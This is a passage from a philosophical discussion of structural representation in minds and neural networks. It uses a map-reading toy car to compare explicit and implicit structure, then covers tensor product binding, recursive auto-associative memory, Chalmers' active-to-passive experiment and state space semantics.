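Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, thinks that critics such as Morgan and the defenders of structural representation probably mean different things by the term. He considers a simplified cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it detects the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The cell's two states and the presence or absence of ultrasound form a trivial homomorphism. On a weak definition, the cell counts as a structural representation if the cricket's use of each state succeeds because the homomorphism holds, which it does. A stricter definition also requires the system to use the *relations* between the states, as someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe uses the distances and connections between the dots as well as the cities they stand for. The cell doesn't meet this definition because the cricket doesn't use any relation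 between "on" and "off".

The stricter definition gives defenders their best reply to Morgan, and it is close to Shea's own position. It excludes the cricket's cell and the vervet calls but admits the rat's place cells. It also admits the autobot's card, because of the card's order. Morgan accepts that simple and complex correspondences differ in degree, but denies that this difference separates representations from other things. The stricter definition instead separates them by whether the system uses relations among the vehicles, however many vehicles there are.

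Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, also defends isomorphism. Strictly speaking, an isomorphism holds between mathematical structures, and a piece of card isn't one. Isaac treats claims of isomorphism as allegorical and holds that the charge of triviality then disappears. This may help with triviality, but we still have to identify which features of the card make the car turn.

Artiga doubts that the stricter definition can support everything its defenders claim. They hold that structural representations are a distinctive and central kind of representation *because* a system exploits their structure. If they define exploitation broadly, simple detectors count as structural representations. If they narrow it by requiring rich structure, sensitivity to relations or offline use, those added requirements may be what explains the distinctiveness, and the things that meet them may not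 form one scientific kind.

An engineer can explain each of the autobot's turns from the slit, the pin and the linkage without calling the card a map. But to explain why this card gets the car to the exit and another sends it into a wall, the engineer also has to compare the order and lengths of the slit's stretches with the corridors of the maze. Explaining how a camshaft works requires the same kind of comparison with the pistons, so anyone who counts the card as a map for this reason should be prepared to say something similar about the camshaft.

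## What "explicit" and "implicit" structure mean

Philosophers use "explicit" and "implicit" for at least four contrasts, and a representational vehicle can be explicit in one sense and implicit in another. The structure that steers the autobot can be called explicit because anyone can point to the notch for the left turn. Many of a network's activation states have no such part, so their structure can be called implicit.

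### Parts that are present and parts that are only recoverable

In one sense, a vehicle has *explicit structure* if some of its physical parts represent the elements of a thing and the arrangement of its parts fixes how those elements are related. These parts must exist for as long as the vehicle does. A vehicle has *implicit structure* if it lacks such parts but a procedure can recover the elements and their relations from it, or from its relations to other states. The same procedure must work for every vehicle of that kind, because a separate rule for each vehicle could already contain the elements and relations it is supposed to recover.

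Gödel numbers, which the logician Kurt Gödel used to turn formulas into arithmetic, have implicit structure. To encode the sequence 3, 5, we raise the first prime number to the power of 3 and the second to the power of 5, and multiply:

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 8 \times 243 = 1944$$

To get the sequence back, we divide 1944 by 2 as many times as we can, which is three (1944, 972, 486, 243), and then by 3, which we can do five times (243, 81, 27, 9, 3, 1). A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so no other sequence of positive whole numbers gives 1944. The reversed sequence 5, 3, for example, gives 864.

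Van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) uses the same number. There, 3 is the code for "not" and 5 is the code for the sentence P, so 1944 encodes "not P". The numeral contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder points out that every printed 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" has one. Being able to factorise numbers at a glance wouldn't change the numeral's shape. Its parts are the digits 1, 9, 4 and 4, and none of them stands for "not" or for P.

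This verdict applies to the decimal numeral and might not hold for other ways of writing the same number. In binary, 1944 is 11110011000, which ends in three zeros because we can halve the number exactly three times. In base three it is 2200000, which ends in five zeros. A machine that counted final zeros could use the end of the binary numeral as a part that stands for the first element of the sequence. We therefore have to specify the physical vehicle before deciding whether a structure is explicit.

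### Concatenative and functional composition

Van Gelder uses Gödel numbers to distinguish two ways of building complex representations from simpler ones. Both start from a stock of basic types, such as "P" and "&", and a grammar that determines which constituents each complex expression has, but not what the expression physically looks like. In a *concatenative* scheme, every token of an expression contains a token of each of its constituents, as "(P&Q)" contains "P". In a *merely functional* scheme, an expression need not contain its constituents' tokens, but there must be general, effective and reliable processes for producing it from its constituents and breaking it back down into them.

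On van Gelder's reading, classical theories of cognition are committed to concatenation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who formulated the idea of a physical symbol system, required the tokens in an expression to stand in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. Tokens must be present in the expression to be next to each other, and tokens that the system had to extract through further processing would not exist until later.

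Networks tend to use functional composition instead. In a network designed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, a pattern of activity over the hidden units stores a sequence, and the network can recover the items in order even though the pattern contains no tokens of them. Van Gelder's slogan is that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". This slightly overstates his view, since he accepts that the distribution of activity levels in such a pattern is an internal structure and denies only that this structure consists of symbols for the items.

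Concatenation is a special case of explicit structure. The symbolic schemes that van Gelder describes also have basic symbols that fall into distinct classes, like the letters of the alphabet. The autobot's card has explicit structure even though it isn't made of symbols from a fixed set, since a straight stretch on the card can have any length.

### How much work the reader has to do

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that explicitness depends on the reader. In his view, the less computation a creature needs to extract information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature. For most people, "the fifth root of 3125" represents 5 less explicitly than the numeral "5" does.

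*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) contrasts this "process" view with a "structural" view. Each view can count something as explicit that the other does not. All the words of the sentence "Police police police police police" are on the page, but most people need some time to work out that it is about police who are policed by other police and who themselves police police. Conversely, a machine with a stored table that lists "1944" beside "3, 5" finds the sequence in one step. The paper defends an intermediate view that keeps a requirement about structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

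The philosopher Andy Clark adds that information is more explicit the more uses a system can put it to. A network might readily answer the question "Do dogs have fur?" but be unable to use the information for anything else. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, rejects Clark's approach. He prefers to say that a system represents something explicitly only if it has a distinct part whose only task at the time is to represent that thing.

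A structural requirement of this sort suits the comparison of card and network better than Kirsh's measure does. On his measure, an activation state could change from implicit to explicit just because another part of the network had learnt to use it, even though the state itself had not changed. Still, his measure is relevant to explaining behaviour, because a system can't benefit from structure that takes it too long to extract. Structure that is implicit in the physical sense may nevertheless be very easy to use.

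### Stated, entailed or built in

Daniel Dennett divides representations into explicit, implicit and tacit, according to how a system comes to have a piece of information. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the three kinds as follows. An explicit representation is a physical object, stored in the system, that has content under some interpretation and that the system can use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that has stored "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as arithmetic requires.

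The autobot has all three kinds of information. The slit for the invented route explicitly represents the corridors and turns. No part of the card stands for the exit's position relative to the start, but the slit and the car's dimensions together imply that the exit is 5.4 m ahead and 1.4 m to the left. The rule that a jog to the left means a left turn is built into the steering linkage, and the scale of 5 cm to the metre is built into the cogs.

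*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) looks more closely at information that a system has without a symbol for it. It starts from Dennett's story about a chess programmer who said that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program never represented such a goal. Cummins describes several ways the remark could be true of such a program.

The information may be in the flow of control. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. Once it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it hasn't stored this anywhere. In the same way, the autobot's pin can be in the 5 cm straight only if the notch to the left has already gone past.

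The information may also be partly in the surroundings. A visitor could find Cummins' house with the directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", but couldn't work out its location without following them through the streets or on a detailed map. The autobot's card depends less on its surroundings because it specifies every distance and angle.

Finally, the information may be in a rule that the system executes. A program might contain and execute the instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins says it would represent this rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". He denies that the program believes the queen should come out early, because it can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or test it against evidence. Spitzer, by contrast, counts tacit information as represented if the structure that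 carries it has that function, as the calculator's circuits do.

None of this settles whether a vehicle has parts. A network's activation state might explicitly represent, in Dennett's sense, that John loves the girl. It would be a physical state with that content, and the network would use it, but it might have no part that stands for John. The contrast between the card and the network therefore depends on the physical sense, in which parts are either present or only recoverable.

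### A sentence, a compressed file and an encrypted map

A written sentence such as "Louise called Abdel" clearly has explicit structure. A compressed image of a street map is a harder case, because compression methods differ. Run-length coding replaces a row of 20 white pixels, 3 black ones and 17 white ones with three pairs: "20, white", "3, black" and "17, white". The pair "3, black" still stands for the piece of street that crosses that row. The PNG format replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier data, and gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. If a street runs straight down the map, the file may describe its top row and then contain little more than instructions to copy that row. Because the codes vary in length, a program also can't tell where one starts until it has decoded those before it. The layout of the streets is therefore implicit, though some coarse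 structure remains explicit, since data for the top of the map usually still come before data for the bottom.

Encryption removes more of the explicit structure. The standard cipher AES mixes the bits in each 128-bit block so thoroughly that changing one bit of the map changes about half the bits in the encrypted block. No smaller part of the block stands for a piece of street. But the structure is still there implicitly, because anyone with the key can decrypt every map in the collection by the same procedure.

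A one-time pad, which uses a new random key as long as the message each time, gives a different result. Suppose a route has two turns, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the sender flips a digit wherever the key has a 1. If the encrypted message is 10, the key 11 turns it into 01, which means left and then right. The key 00 gives right and then left, 10 gives two left turns, and 01 gives two right turns. The encrypted message on its own fits all four routes equally well. The key contributes as much as the encrypted message, like the list someone would need to find their way round India using the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade. The encrypted message therefore doesn't have the structure of the route, even implicitly, although the message and the key together do.

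The table compares these vehicles with the card and the Gödel number. In the table, the compressed file is a PNG and the map is encrypted with AES.

| Vehicle | Are parts for the elements present? | Can its user read them at once? | In Dennett's sense | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The autobot's card | Yes | Yes, with the pin | Explicit | Parts joined end to end, without a fixed stock of symbols |
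| A written sentence | Yes | Usually | Explicit | Concatenative |
| The numeral 1944 | No | No, the user has to factorise it | Explicit | Functional |
| A compressed map | Only coarse ones | No, the user has to decompress it | Explicit | Functional |
| An encrypted map | None smaller than a block | No, the user has to decrypt it | Explicit for a user with the key | Functional, given the key |

All five are alike in Dennett's sense, because each is a stored object that stands for something under an interpretation its user can apply. For the same reason, one person could say that a network has explicit representations and another that its structure is implicit, and the two would not contradict each other.

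### Parts without the shape of the maze

A vehicle can also have explicit parts without being isomorphic to what it represents in the way a map is. For example, this sentence describes the autobot's route: "The 1 m corridor joins the left turn, which follows the 2 m corridor, to the right turn, which leads to the 3 m corridor." It has a phrase for each of the five stretches, but the phrases come in a different order from the stretches, and "3 m" is no longer on the page than "1 m". The verbs and grammar convey the order of the route, and the numerals convey the lengths, so someone who knew no English couldn't learn anything about the maze by measuring the sentence.

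Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (1999), in *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain*, proposed a classification of representations that helps here. Cummins was one of them, and they developed the idea in a longer paper in 2001. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, describes the three kinds that the later paper distinguishes:

- A *structural representation* is isomorphic to what it represents. An accurate map of Boston is an example.
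- A *structural encoding* doesn't share the structure of what it represents, but a general procedure can recover that structure from it. Gödel numbers are encodings of this kind, and so are the tensor products that some networks use.
- A *pure encoding* neither shares the structure nor allows a general procedure to recover it. If a library calls its map of Boston "item 12", the label is a pure encoding.

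The classification was part of a reply to Fodor and his allies, who objected that a network shows systematicity only if someone builds it specially to do so. Cummins and his co-authors pointed out that sentences aren't the only things with systematic variants. Anyone who can imagine a cup to the left of a plate can also imagine the cup to the right, and a visual scene isn't structured like a sentence. If Fodor's side explains this with picture-like representations, it has to accept that much of the mind doesn't work with sentences. If it says instead that inner sentences encode the scene, it has accepted structural encodings and can't object to a network merely for using them.

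Tetzlaff replies that the objection to networks was that their complex representations don't contain their constituents, not that they encode structure. A symbol system could encode a map of the continents as a list of formulas such as $D_{sa} = n$, meaning that South America is $n$ miles from Africa. To represent a map on which the continents have drifted apart, it only has to replace $n$ with a larger number. The list isn't shaped like the map, but each formula contains symbols for the two continents and the distance between them. Yates (2012), reviewing Cummins' *The World in the Head*, raises a different worry, that a system has to recover encoded structure before it can use it.

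Tetzlaff's example shows that "structural encoding" and "implicit structure" don't mean the same thing. Both the list of formulas and the numeral 1944 are structural encodings, but only the list has explicit constituents. An activation state that isn't shaped like a maze might still have parts that represent the corridors, so researchers have to check for such parts separately.

Cummins gives little weight to the structure of symbols. According to Simms, he counts symbolic theories among "use" theories, on which a symbol gets its content from what the system does with it. The word "corridor" isn't shaped like a corridor, and any other word would work as well if the system treated it the same way. The structure that makes the word useful therefore lies outside it, in the system's rules and the word's relations to other symbols.

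Simms answers that symbols have useful structure of their own once a system combines them. The two parts of "red house" correspond to the two parts of the concept, so concatenation roughly reflects content. A machine can respond to this structure directly, as a lock responds to the shape of a key. He admits that some of a symbol's properties are relational. For example, "&" means "and" partly because of what the system lets us infer from "a&b". But he thinks such relations can have effects in a machine only if they ultimately depend on the symbols' physical form.

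His reply works for complex symbols but doesn't undermine Cummins' point about simple ones. The match it shows is also clearer with the concept than with the house, because the house's redness isn't a separate part of the house. Concatenated symbols have explicit structure, but that structure is more like a thought's than a building's or a maze's.

### How to show that a state has parts

We can find the notches in a card by looking, but the parts of a mental state are harder to establish. The systematicity of thought is some evidence that thoughts have parts. However, Lande (2020) points out in *Mental structures* that it doesn't show which parts they have or how these fit together.

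Lande proposes looking at a state's *distributional properties*, which are facts about which other states it can, cannot or must occur with. Suppose the visual state representing a mountain ridge's outline has a state for each peak as a constituent, and a state of this kind can't occur without its constituents. Then nobody can be in the ridge state without also being in the peak states. If someone can be in the ridge state without being in the peak states, then, other things being equal, the peak states aren't constituents of it.

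One of his main examples is an experiment by Claudine Habak and colleagues on how people see outlines. Participants saw an outline between a smaller and a larger one and judged whether it differed from a perfect circle. This was much harder when the bumps and dents of the surrounding outlines lined up with its own. The effect persisted when the experimenters varied the brightness of the surrounding outlines or the direction of tiny fragments of them, but disappeared when the curves no longer lined up. Other experiments found that after someone stares at an outline with pronounced curves for at least 30 seconds, an outline with gentler curves in the same places can look circular. The researchers concluded that the visual state for an outline has states for its curved segments as constituents, so disrupting those states disrupts the whole.

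Lande stresses that geometry doesn't explain these results. A shape consists of its curves, but a state that represents the shape needn't consist of states that represent the curves. For example, the word "star" can represent a five-pointed shape without any part of the word representing a point.

The experiments don't rule out that the visual system first represents the curves and then computes from them a single state for the outline, which doesn't contain them. Hiding the curves would spoil this state too, just as nobody can work out 1944 from the sequence without the 3 and the 5. To show that the curve states are constituents, researchers would need evidence that the outline state can't last without them. The left notch in the autobot's card meets this condition because removing it would leave a different card, whereas 1944 stays on the page if we rub out the 3 and the 5 after multiplying.

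## How an activation state can encode parts it does not contain

The numeral 1944 encodes a sequence because anyone who knows the rule can undo the multiplication. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a similar method for activation states, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of connectionism. It lets a network store a route's turns and their order, even if none of its units stands for a turn.

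### Multiplying turns by positions

Suppose a network has to store a route with two turns, and it uses one pattern of activity for a left turn and another for a right turn. The simplest way to combine the patterns is to add them, unit by unit. But addition ignores order, so "left then right" and "right then left" would give the same activation state.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, avoids this by dividing a structure into *roles*, such as "first turn" and "second turn", and *fillers*, which are the items that occupy the roles. Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler vector by each number in the role vector. The resulting grid of products is called a *tensor product*, written $f \otimes r$. The network then adds the grids for all the fillers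 and roles in the structure:

$$S = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

For a two-turn route, let the turns be $L = (1,0)$ and $R = (0,1)$, and the positions $p_1 = (1,0)$ and $p_2 = (0,1)$. Then "left then right" is

$$L \otimes p_1 + R \otimes p_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The grid is an activation state of four units, which we can write as (1, 0, 0, 1). "Right then left" gives a different state, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

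To find out which turn comes first, the network multiplies the grid by $p_1$. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0, or 1, and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0, or 0. The result is (1,0), the vector for a left turn. Multiplying by $p_2$ gives (0,1), a right turn. Smolensky calls this step *unbinding*. In general,

$$S\,r_i = \sum_j f_j\,(r_j \cdot r_i)$$

where $r_j \cdot r_i$ is the dot product, which we get by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Unbinding returns exactly the right filler if the role vectors are *orthonormal*, which means that the dot product of each role vector with itself is 1 and with any other role vector is 0.

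If two role vectors overlap, multiplying the grid by one of them gives a mixture of their fillers. Suppose we change $p_2$ to (0.6, 0.8), so that its dot product with $p_1$ is 0.6. Multiplying the new grid by $p_1$ gives $L + 0.6R$, or (1, 0.6). Smolensky proves that the network can still recover every filler exactly by multiplying by different vectors, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the first turn, (1, −0.75) works because its dot product is 1 with $p_1$ and 0 with the new $p_2$.

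A network with $n$ role units can have at most $n$ linearly independent role vectors, so some role vectors must overlap if the route is long enough. Smolensky estimates that with 100 role units and randomly chosen role vectors, a network can store about 13 fillers before the unwanted patterns add up to the strength of the right one. He considers this estimate very conservative, because the unwanted patterns partly cancel. Overfilling an activation state makes all the turns less clear, rather than leaving out the last ones as a card that is too short would.

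Smolensky also describes a network that does the unbinding. Its binding units hold the grid, and it has separate groups of units for roles and fillers. When the pattern for $p_1$ appears on the role units, each junction multiplies the activity of a role unit by that of a binding unit and sends the product to a filler unit, which adds up the products it receives. This produces the pattern for a left turn on the filler units. It is a new pattern on different units from those that hold the grid, much as the 3 that someone gets by factorising 1944 is a new numeral.

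### One state, two routes

The same four units could work with other vectors. Let the positions be $p_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $p_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$, and let the turns be $R = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $L = (0.8, -0.6)$. The position vectors are orthonormal, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. "Right then left" is now

$$R \otimes p_1 + L \otimes p_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

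This is the same state that encoded "left then right" before. Someone who measured all four units perfectly could not tell which route the network had stored without also knowing which vectors the rest of the network uses.

The two schemes also differ in whether the state has parts that stand for turns. In the first scheme, each unit stands for one turn in one position, so the state has explicit structure. The top-left unit is active only if the first turn is a left, and the bottom-right unit only if the second turn is a right. Smolensky calls such schemes purely local, and points out that they are used in many networks without being described as tensor products. NETtalk, for example, which learnt to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate unit for each letter in each position. In the second scheme, every unit helps encode both turns, and no unit or group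 of units stands for either.

Damage to a unit shows that this is a physical difference. Suppose the bottom-right unit fails and its activity drops to 0. In the first scheme, unbinding still gives a perfect left turn for the first position but nothing for the second. In the second scheme, the damage distorts both turns. Unbinding gives (0.6, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8) for the first and (0.8, 0) instead of (0.8, −0.6) for the second. The first is now closer to the vector for a left turn than to the one for a right turn, so a network that chose the nearest match would take two lefts. Smolensky notes that local and distributed schemes can behave identically in an undamaged network if all its units are linear, meaning that each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs. They still differ in how they respond to damage and in what they can easily learn.

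These are only two of infinitely many schemes. For any grid $S$ of this size and any pair of orthonormal position vectors,

$$S = (S p_1) \otimes p_1 + (S p_2) \otimes p_2$$

so every choice of positions splits the state into a different pair of patterns. Tetzlaff compares this to the many pairs of numbers that add up to a given number. Most of the resulting patterns don't stand for anything. On his reading of Smolensky, a vector's constituents are the ones we get by following a fixed scheme for translating symbol structures into vectors. Given the scheme, each structure has one vector and each vector has one structure. But the scheme belongs to the theorist's account of the network, and the network doesn't carry it out as a series of instructions.

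The theorist also has to choose the roles. Suppose a network stores the routes "left then right" and "right then left" together by adding their states. In the first scheme, the total is a grid of four 1s. Adding the states for "left then left" and "right then right" gives the same total, so the total doesn't show which pair of routes was stored. Smolensky shows that roles based on neighbours can avoid this kind of ambiguity. If the roles are "followed by a left" and "followed by a right", the two pairs give different totals.

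A scheme uses the same four vectors for all the two-turn routes, and one procedure recovers the turns from every state, whereas the encrypted route needed a new one-time pad key for each message. So the state has the route's structure implicitly, but only relative to a scheme.

### How far the same is true of the card

The card doesn't determine its content by itself either, as the mirror-reversed linkage showed. We can create the same ambiguity in the network by keeping the first scheme's positions and swapping the vectors for left and right.

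The second scheme makes a bigger change than a crossed linkage, which gives the same notches a new meaning. The second scheme splits the state into different patterns, one contributing 0.48 to the top-right unit and the other −0.48. These contributions add up to the unit's activity of 0, so measuring that activity can't reveal either of them. By contrast, the card's two notches are physically separate and can be cut apart.

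This difference depends on both the card's shape and how the car reads it. Simms treats the part of the card touching the steering axle as the car's representation of where it is in the maze. The car can use this part on its own because the pin meets one stretch of the slit at a time. Another machine could measure the slit at 33 points and work out every turn from a weighted sum of all the measurements. Its card's slit would still have visible bends, but unlike the bends in the autobot's card, none of them would represent a turn.

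Looking at more states narrows down which scheme the network could be using. In the first scheme, the state for "right then left" has the rows (0,1) and (1,0). If we unbind that state with the second scheme's vector for the first position, we get (0.8, 0.6), which isn't the second scheme's vector for either turn. A researcher who recorded the states for all four two-turn routes could therefore rule out the second scheme. But the researcher couldn't tell left from right, since swapping the labels gives the same four states.

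### A network that learns its own code

In Smolensky's method, someone has to choose the vectors, and the grids get bigger as structures become more deeply nested. For example, a filler that is itself a two-turn route already takes up four numbers, so binding it to a position represented by two numbers takes eight. Jordan Pollack's *recursive auto-associative memory* (RAAM), a network that van Gelder used as an example, has neither feature. It learns to pack structures of different sizes into a vector of fixed length.

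Pollack, in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, describes two connected networks. The compressor turns two patterns of, say, ten numbers each into one pattern of ten numbers, and the reconstructor turns that pattern back into the original two. To encode the route "left, right, left", the compressor first combines the last two turns into a pattern $a$, then combines the first turn with $a$ into a pattern $b$, which encodes the whole route. To decode the route, the reconstructor splits $b$ into a left turn and $a$, and then splits $a$ into the last two turns. *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* explains the same steps with letters, and adds that the decoder needs a test for when to stop, because otherwise it would also split the pattern for a left turn.

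Pollack trained both networks together by backpropagation until the reconstructor's output matched the compressor's input. The weights, rather than a designer, determine $a$ and $b$, so both change whenever the weights change. Since $a$ is also part of a later input, the training examples change too.

In his first experiment, Pollack trained a RAAM on seven trees of grammatical categories. One had the structure of "the old man lived in the village", with a noun phrase on one branch and a verb phrase on the other. The trained network represented each phrase as a pattern of ten numbers, and it gave similar patterns to phrases of the same type, although it was never given the types. One number seemed to separate sentences from everything else, and another seemed to help pick out phrases with adjectives. These numbers carry information about the whole phrase, but the pattern doesn't contain the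 patterns for its words. Autobot needs a longer card for a longer route, whereas this RAAM uses ten numbers for both a two-word phrase and a seven-word sentence. The fixed size limits what the network can represent, and it could represent only 32 trees besides those it was trained on.

The tree that a RAAM's pattern encodes depends on the reconstructor, just as the grid's content depends on the vectors. Two RAAMs trained from different random weights usually learn different codes, so the reconstructor of one would turn the other's patterns into the wrong trees or nonsense.

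The words can still be fairly accessible. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describes a second network that learnt to read all the words of an encoded sentence at once instead of one at a time. It was trained on 50 encoded sentences. On another 50, which the RAAM had learnt to encode but the second network hadn't seen, it got every word right 81% of the time. Its mistakes usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb.

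### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

If a network always had to recover the parts before doing anything with a structure, a classicist could say that it was just a symbol system with an unusual way of storing its symbols. Smolensky's grids show that this isn't necessary. To reverse a two-turn route in the second scheme, a network can multiply its grid by

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.28\\0.28&-0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

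This matrix swaps $p_1$ and $p_2$, whatever the fillers are. Multiplying the state for "right then left" by $T$ gives the state for "left then right" in one step, without either turn appearing separately. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2023) applies this idea to trees. The system it describes converts symbolic operations on trees into matrix operations on tensors, and a trained component chooses which operation to apply next.

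People design the operations in these systems, but Pollack showed that a network could also learn one. He used a larger RAAM that had encoded sentences such as "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John". It could represent all 16 sentences of the form "X loved Y" in which X and Y are each one of four people. Pollack trained a second network on 12 of these sentences to turn the pattern for "X loved Y" into the pattern for "Y loved X", and it got the other four right. This was a small test, especially since four of the 16 sentences have the same person as X and Y and so don't change when reversed.

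In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) describes a larger experiment, which he first published in 1990. The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A RAAM learnt to encode all 250 as patterns of 13 numbers and to decode them. The passive sentences have a more complicated tree than the active ones, so the task required more than swapping two words.

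Chalmers then trained a separate network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen active sentences and their passive versions, then gave it the patterns for the other 50 active sentences and used the RAAM to decode its outputs. All 50 were correct. Training in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also gave 100% accuracy on new sentences.

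A look-up table that had only memorised the 75 pairs could not have handled the other 50 sentences. Chalmers concludes that the network responded systematically to the structure in the patterns, even though the patterns didn't contain the words as parts and nothing decoded the patterns first. This is good evidence that a network can use implicit structure directly, but weaker evidence about how widely it can apply what it has learnt.

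The RAAM had trained on all 50 test sentences, which were new only to the second network. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers noted that the RAAM had only limited success with new sentences when he trained it on a random sample. The same paper attributes this to the codes he had chosen for the words, and reports 100% success on his original sentences with different codes. So the limitation may not apply to RAAMs in general.

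The test sentences also resembled the training sentences. Each sentence has 12 others that differ from it by one word, and on average about seven of these were in the training set. With 75 random sentences, every name almost certainly appeared both as a subject and as an object. The network was never tested on John as the lover after being trained on him only as the beloved, which a person could easily handle. Simms describes its performance as a kind of guessing based on similarities between patterns. The guesses must have depended on who did what to whom, or the network would have mixed up some of the 50 sentences. But his objection is a reason to doubt that it would have correctly processed a name in an unfamiliar position.

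Chalmers used training to produce a network that could do the task, and left out some sentences to check that it hadn't just memorised the others. He doesn't present the network as a model of how people learn. People don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form the passive.

The test scores also don't show what happens inside the second network. Chalmers is right that it has no separate decoding stage, but some of its 13 hidden units might respond to a particular name or verb. To find out, someone would have to examine or alter those units, as researchers have done with later networks.

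Fodor and Brian McLaughlin responded to Smolensky in 1990. They disputed whether constituents that aren't physically present can cause anything, and they repeated Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that nothing about networks requires them to be systematic. Chalmers replies that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. He thinks the relevant question is whether a network of the right kind would develop under any normal conditions. He admits that connectionists had no account of this yet, because little was known about psychological development.

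## Structure across a network's states and in its connection weights

Chalmers' second network turned an active sentence into a passive one in a single pass. Driving a route, however, takes a series of commands in the right order, and a network's activation state at one moment may determine only the next command. Some philosophers look for the rest of the route in the relations among the states the network goes through, and others in its connection weights.

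### A network that drives the route

In a *recurrent* network, the hidden units send their activity back to one another, so each state depends on the one before. The following invented network is small enough to work through by hand. It drives the car along the autobot's route, which has corridors of 2 m, 1 m and 3 m. At each step it gives one of three commands: forward 1 m, turn left or turn right.

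The network has two hidden units, with activities $x$ and $y$. At each step, four weights produce the new activities from the old ones:

$$x' = 0.71x - 0.71y, \qquad y' = 0.71x + 0.71y$$

If we plot $(x, y)$ as a point, these weights move it 45 degrees round a circle at each step. Two output units then read the state. The left unit multiplies $x$ by −0.38 and $y$ by 0.92 and adds the results. The right unit does the same with −0.92 and −0.38. Either unit switches on if its sum is above 0.9, and the car drives forward if both are off. Someone starts the network in the state (0.92, 0.38) and switches it off after eight steps:

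| Step | Activation state | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.92, 0.38) | forward |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.92) | forward |
| 3 | (−0.38, 0.92) | left |
| 4 | (−0.92, 0.38) | forward |
| 5 | (−0.92, −0.38) | right |
| 6 | (−0.38, −0.92) | forward |
| 7 | (0.38, −0.92) | forward |
| 8 | (0.92, −0.38) | forward |

At the third step, the left unit's sum is 0.38² + 0.92², or 0.99. At the second and fourth steps it is only 0.70, so the unit stays off.

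Neither hidden unit stands for a corridor or a turn. The second unit has an activity of 0.92 both at the second step, when the car drives forward, and at the third, when it turns left. The two units' activities together make the car turn left at the third step, but no part of that state stands for the 1 m corridor that comes next. The weights produce the later states from this one, so the same state could lead to a different route if the weights were different.

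### Positions in a space of states

The eight states occur in the same order as the eight moves, so the series matches the route even though no single state does. In the philosopher Paul Churchland's theory of content, *state space semantics*, what an activation state represents depends on its position among all the states that the trained network can be in. Training sorts these states into groups, and each group has a typical member, or prototype, near its middle. Churchland treats the lasting arrangement of prototypes as a map of the network's subject matter. On this view, the current state is like the marker that shows a car's position on a satellite navigation display.

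NETtalk, a network that learnt to pronounce written English, was an early example. When researchers grouped its hidden states by how close together they were, the states for vowels formed one large group and the states for consonants another. Simms observes that the relations among NETtalk's states resemble the relations among the speech sounds they represent, although no individual state resembles its sound.

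Churchland also used a face-recognition network by the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell. It had 4,096 input units, one for each pixel of a 64 by 64 photograph, and 80 units in its middle layer. Each photograph therefore produced a point in an 80-dimensional space. Two points were close together if the faces were alike in the ways that mattered for the network's training.

This kind of match is called *second-order resemblance*. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2005) distinguish it from first-order resemblance, in which two things share a physical property such as colour or mass. A mercury thermometer relies on second-order resemblance. The column's length varies systematically with the temperature, so relations among lengths match relations among temperatures. Brains can't turn red or square to represent red or square things, but their states could be related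 to one another as colours or shapes are. Artiga lists Churchland, O'Brien and Opie among the defenders of structural representation.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks arrange their states in this way. He compared many networks that sorted samples by colour and found that their prototypes had very similar arrangements, even when the networks had different numbers of units. The arrangements also matched independent descriptions of how people judge colours to be related. This is the best evidence for state space semantics, because it shows that successful colour networks share the relations among their states even though their weights may have nothing obvious in common.

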